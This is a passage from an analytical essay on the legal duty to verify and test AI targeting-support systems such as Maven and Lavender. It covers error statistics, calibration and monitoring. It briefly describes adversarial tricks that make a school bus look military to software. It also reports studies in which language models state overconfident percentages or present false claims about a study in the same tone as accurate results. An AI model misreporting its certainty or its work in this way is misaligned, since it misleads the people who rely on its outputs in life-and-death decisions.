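But feasibility has never depended only on wealth. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, examines a war in which the enemy shuts down satellite imagery, navigation, precision guidance and instant communication. An American division would still have a duty to verify, but it could do little more than a much poorer army until its systems were restored. It would then have to use them. Since the demands on a single division can change this much from one day to the next, it is not very strange that they differ between two armies.

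The objection about incentives is stronger. An army is unlikely to give up a system like Maven to avoid some extra checking, because it wants the speed, but it could much more easily decline to buy a module whose only purpose is to find civilians. A duty limited to equipment the army already owns does not prevent this. Trapp's proposed duty to build capacity would, but states have not accepted it. For now, closing this gap is mainly a matter for legislators and defence ministries.

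The rules on doubt bind every attacker, whatever its resources, so they also protect civilians whose attacker is poorly equipped. A shortage of equipment may excuse a missing check, but not an attack made in doubt. For example, a militia with no drones may have done everything feasible by asking two shopkeepers about a building. If it is still unsure whether the building is a military target, it must not attack.

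### When a good record becomes a reason to check less

AI could also lower the amount of checking the law requires. Under Wolf's test, a more accurate system needs less checking because it leaves fewer mistakes for a reviewer to find. A commander could therefore argue that the software is now so accurate that human review is no longer worth the delay. Human Rights Watch fears that standards will fall in this way, with states coming to accept limited human judgement and substituting probabilities for legal assessment.

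The argument has some merit. Jensen contends that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. If an automated check reliably caught more errors than a tired lieutenant, requiring the lieutenant to do the job would be hard to justify to the people the automated check saved. An army might also sensibly move reviewers from radar sites, where its software rarely makes mistakes, to phone records, where it often does.

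But a good record may be due to the reviewers as much as to the software. Woodcock and Dorsey answer the claim that AI outperforms people by pointing out that people and software produce results together. Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 40 of those 50. Of the 960 that remain, ten are wrong, or about 1%. If a commander sees that figure and abolishes the review as unnecessary, the error rate will rise to 5%.

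Greater accuracy can also encourage greater use. If the share of wrong nominations falls from 5% to 1% while the total rises from 100 to 1,000 a week, wrong nominations double from five to ten a week. Each review prevents fewer mistakes on average, so Wolf's balance may favour dropping the reviews even though more civilians are at risk. The stricter reading of "everything feasible" avoids this result because it requires any practicable check unless the attacker can identify a serious military disadvantage.

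In practice, each safeguard can become an excuse for neglecting the other. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, observes that people often regard errors in decision-support AI as non-critical because they presume a human will correct them. The officers who described Lavender reported the opposite presumption, that they could skip the review because the software was usually right. If an army holds both beliefs, neither the software nor the human review is a reliable check. The IDF's stated rule that the tools are never sufficient on their own, however accurate, addresses this danger well if officers follow it.

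### One nomination, two forces

Suppose two forces are considering the same proposed target, a walled warehouse on the edge of a town. A four-year-old record lists it as a militia's munitions store, but an aid agency has since taken it over to distribute food. Each force has a recent satellite image and two analysts. One force also has software that compares the recent image with an older one and flags changes.

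The software flags a new gate and a covered area where people queue. The force that has the software must run the comparison, which takes seconds, and then look into the result. The other force needs about half an hour to compare the images by eye, which is also feasible because the warehouse will not move. Both forces should discover at least enough to hold their fire, and the software only saves the first force some time.

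Now suppose an ambiguous phone call suggests that the militia will empty the building in fifteen minutes. The force with the software must still run it. The other force cannot finish the comparison in that time, so it does not breach the duty to verify by skipping it. But it then has only an old record and an unclear call to rely on, and if these do not give it reasonable grounds to believe that the building still holds munitions, it must not attack.

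Suppose each force has 200 such targets and ten of the records are out of date. The software flags 80% of the buildings whose use has changed and 10% of the others, or 27 in all. An analyst who compares the images for half an hour notices 90% of changes of use.

| | Records people examine | Analyst hours | Out-of-date records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| With the software, flagged records only | 27 | 13.5 | About 3 |
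| With the software, all records | 200 | 100 | 1 |

The force without the software takes a little over four days, with each analyst working twelve hours a day, and misses one bad record. The force with the software can finish the flagged records on the first day, but if it stops there, it will miss about three bad records. Two of these are buildings the software failed to flag, and the analysts overlook roughly one more among the buildings it flagged.

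If there is no military reason to attack before the fifth day, the force with the software should therefore examine the other 173 records. It must make the checks it still has time for, even though its list was about 95% correct before anyone checked it, which would be sure enough to attack under Norway's test of "more likely than not" and perhaps under stricter ones.

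## What testing should deployers owe?

To work out how many records its analysts still need to examine, an army must know how many bad ones its software misses. It has to learn this by testing, preferably before the software influences a real attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only advises.

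### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adopts a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By that definition, Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Habsora all need a review because they help staff identify or find targets, even though people make the final decisions.

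The ICRC also wants reviews of decision-support AI, because it is built into a weapon platform or because it influences how a force uses its weapons. Blanchard and Bruun, who report this position, consider the question unsettled because states have not addressed it systematically.

Buchan's reading fits the purpose of Article 36, but it is hard to decide which software to exclude. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. Yet bad maps contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, so a mapping tool can also lead an attacker to the wrong building.

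The United States and Israel, which have the best-known targeting software, have the weakest obligations under this article because they are not parties to the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. It also reviews only "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would probably exclude a program that only recommends targets. Israel praises legal reviews but does not call them a customary duty. Compliance seems poor even among the Protocol's more than 170 parties. Buchan cites a 2019 article reporting that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews.

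A review may also be less demanding than people expect, because reviewers assess whether the normal use of a system can be lawful, not how well the system works. Software that was wrong half the time might pass if reviewers accepted that careful staff could still use it lawfully.

The more useful part of a review is the conditions it can attach. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle with instructions that confine it to the first setting, but needs separate test results for each setting to write them.

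### Testing as part of the duty to verify

Article 57 provides a firmer legal basis for testing, because it applies whether or not the software counts as a "means of warfare", and because the United States and Israel accept a duty to verify targets. Article 57 does not mention testing, but Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that the duty to verify covers the reliability of the software as well as the target. If so, it implies a duty to test where testing is feasible.

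No court has adopted this reasoning, and it sets no pass mark. It does not require a separate test if staff establish every target from independent evidence and give the software's output no weight. But few armies that buy such software to move faster are likely to use it this way for long.

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that states should prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law, rather than wait for evidence of harm. The Protocol does not state a burden of proof in those terms, but the armed force controls the software, the test data and the staff, so it can reasonably be expected to produce the evidence. The ICRC warned in 2024 that some states treat "all feasible" precautions more as a policy option than as a legal obligation. The same could happen to testing if governments describe it only as good practice.

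### What the British and American rules require

The most detailed public policy is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It explicitly covers decision-support tools and software that recognizes objects in surveillance imagery. The policy uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

Under the compulsory clauses, teams must set performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI, and show that it meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must test the system across its whole "operational design domain" (the conditions it is designed for), including the edges. They must also show that it behaves safely when it meets something outside that domain. The clauses on reporting how much of the domain the tests covered are only recommendations.

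These requirements are less strict than they look. JSP 936 is internal policy, not legislation. It sets no maximum error rate, and teams that cannot comply may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". By 2025, however, each major defence organization had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to take charge of it, according to the UK Defence Journal.

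The Pentagon also has rules and guidance on testing. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

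In January 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, changed its priorities. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new AI strategy, describes a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It is supposed to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. The board therefore appears able to waive rules that exist only in a departmental manual.

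Shoker and Dorsey report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* records narrower and more ambiguous wording. Hegseth applied the phrase to "barriers to" several things, including test and evaluation, and those barriers could be obstacles to testing or the tests themselves. The power to waive tests is better evidence for Shoker and Dorsey's concern than the speech, although its existence does not show that anyone has waived a test for targeting software.

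The demand for testing is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Iran campaign had begun with the strike on the Minab school. Stanley (2026), testifying for the department before the House Armed Services Committee, also in May, said that after the campaign the question was how to scale AI-enabled warfare to over three million users, "not whether it works".

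### What international texts ask for

NATO's members promised in 2021 to test military AI throughout its life, as one of their principles of responsible use. In 2024 a NATO review board was developing a certification standard, which the UK Ministry of Defence said would inform later versions of the ministry's policy. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, also calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses. These are political commitments, so a state that ignores them does not break a treaty.

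The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 and the blueprint from that year's summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are not binding either. Blanchard and Bruun cite both as evidence that states accept that military AI must comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for legal decisions. These general points do not specify how many trials an army should run. Human Rights Watch has asked states to start a process to develop common practices on testing, auditing and review after an operation.

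| Text | Force |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binds parties to the Protocol; its application to decision-support AI is disputed |
| Article 57 | Binds parties, and others through custom; testing follows only by inference |
| JSP 936, "must" clauses | Compulsory within the UK ministry, with room for exceptions |
| JSP 936, "should" clauses | Recommended |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Compulsory within the US department, but apparently open to waiver where no statute applies |
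| Department of Defense guidebook | Advice |
| NATO principles and Political Declaration | Political commitments |
| UN resolution and REAIM blueprint | Not binding |

### What a test should measure

A single accuracy figure can hide the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose the software gets 2% of 900 test images wrong in clear weather and 30% of 100 wrong in snow. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but the rate for a brigade fighting in snow could be much higher. Testers should therefore report errors separately by type of target, sensor, weather and region.

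They also need to separate false positives from false negatives and account for the mix of cases in the test. The software in the earlier city example flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. If testers try it on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians, it will flag 900 fighters and ten civilians, so only about 1% of its nominations will be wrong. In the city, where civilians outnumber fighters 49 to one, 35% will be wrong. A test with equal numbers can measure both error rates, but the army has to recalculate the share of wrong nominations for the place where it will use the software.

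Testers must also know the correct answer for each test case. This is fairly easy for vehicles, because testers can park real launchers and lorries in a field. For suspected fighters, they need independent evidence of who was one, and the available files may contain the same phone records that the software used. The reported check of Lavender measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is not the same as whether they were targetable. If an army can't establish the correct answers, it hasn't measured the software's error rate, however many names it has checked, and it has little basis for treating the software's scores as evidence against anyone.

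The Minab strike suggests testing how the software handles outdated records. Testers could collect several hundred sites whose use has changed, such as barracks that became schools, and give the software only the old entries and whatever recent images it would normally have. They would then count how often it recommended those sites as targets. The test should also include unchanged sites, because otherwise software that flagged every record as doubtful would get a perfect score.

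Deployers should test separately whether a system recognizes protected sites. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) points out that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognize humanitarian workers. Aid workers can look like soldiers to a machine because they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. The article proposes pass/fail tests that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, was present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that someone had validated the system for local aid organizations and civilian conditions.

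The proposals are sensible, but the legal argument goes slightly too far. The article treats the lack of a written requirement to test for emblems as a breach of the duty to take precautions, but an army could run such tests without one. The article's examples are also uncertain. It suggests that software may have mistaken water jugs for explosives before strikes in Kabul in 2021 and Lebanon in 2023, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how those targets were selected.

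Most schools carry no emblem, so emblem tests would not protect them. The test set should include unmarked schools, clinics and food warehouses as well as marked ambulances, seen at night and from different angles. Enemies may also misuse emblems. *A Next Generation Protective Emblem* explores signals that software could authenticate, but until signals like these are in use, the safest response to a detected emblem is to hold the target nomination while a person investigates.

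Deception can also make civilian objects look military. Buchan describes attacks in which someone alters a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Testers should try such tricks because an enemy might use them to provoke an atrocity.

Measuring speed cannot replace this testing. The Pentagon told Congress that a civilian-environment layer for Maven and an AI assistant had cut the time to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The centre that developed these tools shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025, so it has far fewer people to check whether they work.

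### Testing software and reviewers together

Even a thorough test of the software leaves out the people who act on its output. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a test should cover the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work together.

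An army could test this with the kind of experiment suggested earlier, in which serving analysts review a queue of nominations containing known errors. Some would work with the software and some without it, all at the pace the commander plans to use in war. The comparison matters because people with an imperfect aid can do worse than people without one, as students did in the flight-simulation experiment. It would also give the army an error rate for its existing methods. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that a team replacing human decisions with AI may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one, but the team would need to measure both risks to make that argument.

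The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people miss more errors when they seldom see any. This makes the test longer. If 2% of nominations are wrong, testers need 5,000 nominations to include 100 errors. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 833 hours, or seven days for ten analysts working twelve hours a day. If the analysts catch 80 of the 100 errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to show whether the review is a real safeguard.

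Vendors' tests are not enough. Shoker (formerly head of OpenAI's geopolitics team) and Dorsey write that AI companies mostly test language models in static settings, and that their safety tests leave out the law of war and military decision support. Buchan notes that a state buying a new weapon or means of warfare must do its own legal review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's. The buyer should also measure error rates itself, because they depend partly on how tired its analysts will be, which the seller does not know.

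### How many trials are enough?

If testers show the software *n* civilians and it wrongly flags none of them, its false positive rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest false positive rate that the test has not ruled out at that level of confidence.

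| Independent trials with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

A run of 300 clean trials therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 1%. The software in the city example had a false positive rate of 1% and wrongly nominated 9,800 civilians, yet it would pass a test on 300 civilians without an error about one time in twenty. To show that no more than 5% of its nominations in that city would be civilians, the army would need to establish a false positive rate below about 0.1%, which takes roughly 3,100 clean trials.

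One mistake in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 474 trials in total, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten videos with 30 frames each contain 300 images, but if the software tends to get a whole video right or wrong, the testers have effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. Vendors can produce many test images this way without learning much.

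Reporting results separately for each combination of conditions requires many more trials. Four types of target, three sensors, three kinds of weather and two regions make 72 combinations, so testing each one 300 times would take 21,600 trials. For some combinations, the army may not have 300 real examples. It can add artificial images, although the UK Ministry of Defence cautions that AI may pick up on different features of the data than a person would.

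An army should use the software only for combinations it has tested, but it does not have to test them all. If it has tested only daylight video of vehicles in open country, it can approve that use and leave the others until later. Conditions attached to an Article 36 review work the same way. How much testing the army must do then depends on how widely it wants to use the system.

### When to test again

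Test results apply only to the software version and conditions tested. The UK ministry requires testers to check both new and existing behaviour after an update, since a model that learns to recognize a new launcher may get worse at recognizing buses. Teams must also analyse the differences when they move AI from one operational system to another.

Lawyers disagree about when such a change calls for a new legal review. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their life. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change, such as one that lets defensive software attack enemy networks, but not after a drone is made lighter to save fuel. That threshold is reasonable for legal review but too loose for testing, because engineers may consider an update minor and discover only by testing that it has doubled the number of false positives.

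Changing the threshold also requires new results. If testers keep the score that the software gave each case, they can calculate the error rates at other thresholds without repeating the trials. An officer who wants to lower the threshold, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, could then see the probable effect on civilians before doing so.

The American 30-day target leaves time for serious testing if the army has prepared for it. The army can quickly rerun stored cases through a new model, and the test with ten analysts described above takes a week. But if eight companies each supplied a new targeting model, the same team would need about eight weeks to test them all. The department would have to employ more testers, accept fewer models or miss its target. Testers should also replace some of the cases each time, because developers who know the test will tend to build models that pass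 it.

### Monitoring and suspension

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), calls for evaluation to continue after fielding because testing every operating condition beforehand is impossible. JSP 936 likewise requires teams to monitor both the AI's performance and its environment, in case conditions move outside those for which the system is approved.

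A simple method is to investigate a random sample. Suppose tests found that 5% of nominations were wrong. Each week, staff draw 100 nominations at random and spend half an hour checking each against sources the software did not have, which takes 50 hours in total. The commander suspends the system if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 5%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance of suspension is about 55% in the first week and 80% within two weeks. If it has risen to 15%, the chance in the first week is about 94%.

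The sample must include nominations that reviewers approved, because mistakes among these are the most likely to kill someone. Waiting for reports of civilian deaths is a much less reliable way to find such mistakes, as the Pentagon's undercounting of misidentification in Iraq and Syria suggests.

If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to stop using it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. An army should set those bounds in advance, because a commander in the middle of an offensive will find reasons to continue. Sensible grounds for suspending a system include a failed weekly sample, an untested update, use in conditions the test didn't cover, and a serious error that may recur, such as recommending a marked hospital as a target. The army should also suspend approvals if it no longer has enough reviewers to work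 at the pace it tested.

The army could suspend the software without switching everything off, either by returning to the previous version or by still using the software to find radars but not people. It should also recheck any approved targets from the faulty version that have not yet been attacked. Commanders will be reluctant to suspend the software if analysts can't work without it, so staff need to practise the manual procedure.

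### Testing during a war

A government under attack may object that it cannot spend months testing software while its soldiers are dying. Testing is a precaution, so it is required only when feasible. The enemy may also change its tactics or equipment before testing ends, making the results out of date. An army that waited for 21,600 trials before using a program that spots incoming tanks could lose a battle for very little humanitarian benefit, because an analyst can look at the picture and see whether there is a tank.

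The objection is much weaker for software that rates people by their phone records. A picture can help confirm that a target is a tank, but when the software relies on phone records, much of that assurance has to come from testing. It also matters who created the urgency, because a country that chooses when to begin a campaign can usually finish its tests first.

Even in an emergency, an army can run new software for a few days without acting on its output, while analysts work as before, and then compare the results. It can begin with targets far from civilians and expand as evidence accumulates. At half an hour per case, ten analysts can check 300 cases in little more than a day. A check of that size will usually expose a very high error rate, though it can't establish that the rate is very low.

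If even that is impossible, urgency may excuse skipping the test. Staff may then use an untested nomination to decide where to point a drone, but they should not count the score as evidence that the person is a fighter.

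## What should deployers report about uncertainty?

A force can learn from testing how often its software is wrong. An officer reviewing a nomination may instead see a score such as 90% beside a name or a building, and read it as the chance that the nomination is correct. That can be a serious mistake even if the software has passed its tests.

### Why a score is not a probability

The score a model calculates for a person may measure how closely he resembles known fighters or where he ranks among everyone assessed. A Lavender rating of 90, for example, does not necessarily mean that 90 in every 100 people with that rating are militants.

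People can read a score as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. A force can check this by grouping past nominations by score and counting how many in each group were correct. Suppose 1,000 nominations scored 90% and 780 were correct. The system is overconfident by 12 percentage points at that score, and an officer who accepts all 1,000 expecting 100 mistakes will get 220.

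Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, 20,000 of them fighters, a system that gave every resident a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell fighters from civilians. Scores also have to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity.

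The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the nominations into bands by score, measure the gap in each band between the average score and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more nominations:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in band b − share correct in band b|

Here n_b is the number of nominations in band b and N is the total. The table adds two hypothetical bands to the 1,000 nominations above.

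| Average score | Nominations | Correct | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 12 |
| 70% | 600 | 396 | 66% | 4 |
| 50% | 400 | 216 | 54% | 4 |

The ECE of 8 points hides the 12-point gap in the band that officers are most likely to act on. Because ECE ignores the direction of errors, it also doesn't show that the system is underconfident in the lowest band. ECE also depends on the choice of bands, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If testers merged the two lower bands, the opposite errors would nearly cancel and the ECE would fall to 6.4 points, even though the system was the same.

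A second measure, the Brier score, does not group answers into bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A correct answer at 90% has a squared difference of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. Deployers should report both measures, but an officer reviewing a nomination needs the row of the table that applies to it.

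### What happens when the population changes

Suppose a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate in the city with 20,000 fighters. That city has 49 civilians for every fighter, so a fighter must be 441 times as likely as a civilian to receive this score (9 × 49). If the army moves the software to a city of the same size with 2,000 fighters, there are 499 civilians for every fighter. The screen still shows 90% for a person with this score, but the odds that the person is a fighter are now 441 to 499, a probability of about 47%.

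Calibration can also fail while the system stays in the first city. If displacement makes civilians there three times as likely to receive the score, the true figure drops from 90% to 75%.

Engineers can correct a miscalibrated model if they have enough recent outcomes. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) recalibrated a model that predicted rain in Australia, cutting its expected calibration error (ECE) from about 8.9 points to 0.8. They had roughly ten years of daily weather records, and anyone can check by the next evening whether it rained.

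An army seldom gets such clear answers. Staff who reject a nomination may never learn whether the man was a fighter, and a strike can destroy the evidence of what a building contained. The attacker often decides for itself who the dead were. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) adds that it is hard to find data that represent the next situation, because war is uncertain and volatile and enemies try to deceive each other.

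Overconfidence is harder to detect in a small sample. If staff can check only 20 nominations scored 90% and find 16 correct, the true share of correct nominations is probably between 58% and 92%, so they cannot tell whether the system is overconfident. With 78 correct out of 100, the range is about 69% to 85%, low enough to show overconfidence. A force without such a record of checked nominations for the region where it is fighting should not display a percentage. It can label the score "uncalibrated" or show only a rank.

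### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer needs to know what evidence a nomination is based on, as well as how strong it looks. If the software nominates a building as a munitions store, the screen might show the following.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured record | 78 of the last 100 checked nominations with this score were correct |
| Sources | One intercepted call, one satellite image, one database entry |
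| Last observation | Call: yesterday. Image: nine days ago. Entry: four years ago |
| Conflicting evidence | An analyst reported food deliveries last month |
| Weak conditions | No tests on buildings in dense towns |
| Status | On hold until staff obtain a new image |

Some military manuals already require much of this information, though not specifically for software. Sari cites a Danish requirement for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other, and a French one that target folders contain recent information. A label can help staff apply such rules only if it distinguishes the date someone last observed the building from the date someone last renewed its entry. The screen should also show any doubts analysts have recorded, such as the unlinked note about the Minab school.

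Zhou and Greipl recommend that users have the means and time to cross-check an output against another source. To do this, users need to know which sources the software has already used. If a call and a database entry both came from one informant, the screen should show them as one source.

When a language model writes the summary, each statement needs its own source. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) proposes "receipts", links from each statement to a specific file that somebody else can open and check. An ordinary citation is weaker because a model can cite a real document that does not support its claim. While Sánchez was preparing the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave him accurate tables from his results along with three false claims about the study, in much the same tone. Checking only the numbers would not have exposed the false claims.

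Agreement among several models is weaker confirmation than it looks. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of the pattern depended heavily on how he marked the answers.

### When the system should abstain

A system should also be able to return no nomination, with a reason such as "last image too old". The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the score is low. In the table of 2,000 nominations, abstaining in the lowest band would withhold 184 wrong nominations and 216 correct ones, but the 220 wrong nominations that scored 90% would still reach the reviewer.

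Abstention therefore has to depend on more than the score. The software should abstain when its data are older than a set limit, when it is working outside the conditions in which the force tested it, or when sources contradict each other on the fact that makes the target lawful. Engineers can program these rules without knowing whether any particular nomination is right. After an abstention, staff may investigate for themselves, but they must not treat it as a sign that the software detected nothing that would rule out an attack.

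Some real targets will escape while staff look for newer data, so a commander facing an imminent attack should be able to override the age limit if he records the reason.

### Does displayed confidence improve decisions?

Badly calibrated confidence does harm, and most people don't notice it. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. The rate of misuse, meaning reliance on the AI when it was wrong, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with a well-calibrated one.

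Good calibration may not be enough. Nizri and colleagues showed people probabilities of rain, or of a borrower repaying a loan, and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Calibration alone did little to bring their decisions closer to the model's predictions. Participants followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed figures for the way people misjudge probabilities. For instance, if people treat 90% as 80%, the researchers would display 90% when the true figure was 80%. Participants reported about the same level of trust whichever version they saw.

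Armed forces should not copy this adjustment. It would show a false figure to the officer responsible for the decision and record it in the file that investigators read afterwards. The experiments also measured how closely people followed the model, and following it is desirable only when it is right.

Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and others that is more useful for designing a reviewer's screen. Displaying a model's confidence helped people adjust how far they trusted it, but this alone did not improve their joint decisions. Those decisions partly depended on whether the person knew something that could make up for the model's errors. Deployers therefore have good reason to give reviewers a separate source to look at, because a more precise confidence percentage gives them no new information about the target.

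Longer explanations may not help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 48.8%, though participants had become more confident. They would have done better by accepting every answer, since the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and that explaining its uncertainty did not change how much they said they relied on the AI.

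None of these experiments involved targeting, and trained analysts might use the same information better. But a force that adds a confidence figure to its screens has little reason to assume that review will improve. It should test the display, as it would test the software, by planting errors for its own staff to find.

### How well do language models state their confidence?

An officer can ask one of Maven's language models how likely its answer is to be correct and get a percentage. The model generates this figure as part of its text, and the reliability of such figures varies greatly from model to model.

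On the 200 multiple-choice questions in ConfidenceBench, the best Brier score among 15 models was 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. The worst was 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

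Sánchez's test was closer to staff work because models had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in most of its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in its most confident answers when the folder held only the relevant documents, but was overconfident by 4.6 points when they were mixed with others. A force that calibrates a model on only relevant documents should therefore expect worse results in a real intelligence database.

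In the buried condition, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. Revised marking reduced that share to about half, which is still high. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining, so this is weak evidence about whether they could. The ConfidenceBench results are more encouraging. When nobody could answer a question without special access, the better models usually stated a confidence of about 25%, the figure for a pure guess. That test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez works for a company, Toryx, so larger independent tests would be useful.

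*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a much narrower task, identifying which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The models also differed consistently in their average confidence, so if a force replaces one model with another, the percentages on its screens may rise without any new evidence about the targets. This is a particular risk under the American policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release.

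The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average stated probability of success on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Predicting success at research is very different from recognizing a vehicle, so this gap can't be used to estimate how a targeting model would perform.

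However, the model's ranking of the problems was useful. It solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher (four of 17), but only 7% of the others (five of 70). A badly calibrated score can likewise help an army decide which leads its analysts should examine first, but it should not count as evidence of how likely a person is to be a fighter.

### Should legal certainty have a number?

Norway's test, "more likely than not", sets the threshold at 50%. "Reasonable certainty" specifies no threshold, so one force could choose 80% and another 95%, and both could defend their choice from the wording.

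A force has a good practical reason to choose a figure. Software that sorts people by score needs a threshold, so somebody will choose one whether or not the lawyers take part. Sari makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, whose operators fix in advance how certain a match must be. If the force writes its figure down, lawyers can challenge it, and an officer cannot quietly lower it when there are too few targets.

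The figure must apply to the measured share of nominations that are correct. If a force required 90% and relied on the overconfident scores in the first example, only 78% of its targets would be lawful. In the city with 2,000 fighters, about 47% of nominations with a score of 90% are correct, so they would fail even Norway's test.

Even an accurate probability does not show whether anyone has examined the individual or whether more observation would help, and both matter legally. Suppose an army knows that 90 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, but knows nothing about any one of them. On that evidence, each man, including a civilian cook, has a 90% chance of being a fighter. A week of watching one man might also produce a figure of 90%. In the first case, nobody has carried out the individual examination that Israel's Supreme Court required, and an hour of observation might be enough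 to pick out the cook. The duty to verify requires that hour of observation if it is feasible, however high the probability already is.

A fixed number also cannot vary with the stakes, which is why Sari and others prefer a variable standard. Dorsey sees a broader trend in warfare towards turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds. American forces once set limits on expected civilian deaths, and a strike expected to exceed them needed higher-level approval. The limits only determined who had to decide, but critics feared that commanders would come to see any number of deaths below the limit as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the limits from its doctrine by 2018.

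A number is therefore most useful as a minimum. Staff should not attack anyone whose measured probability is below it. If the probability is higher, they still have to make every feasible check and consider whether the stakes call for more certainty. Using the number this way keeps its main benefit, which is that others can check whether the force met it.

### What commanders and legal advisers need to know

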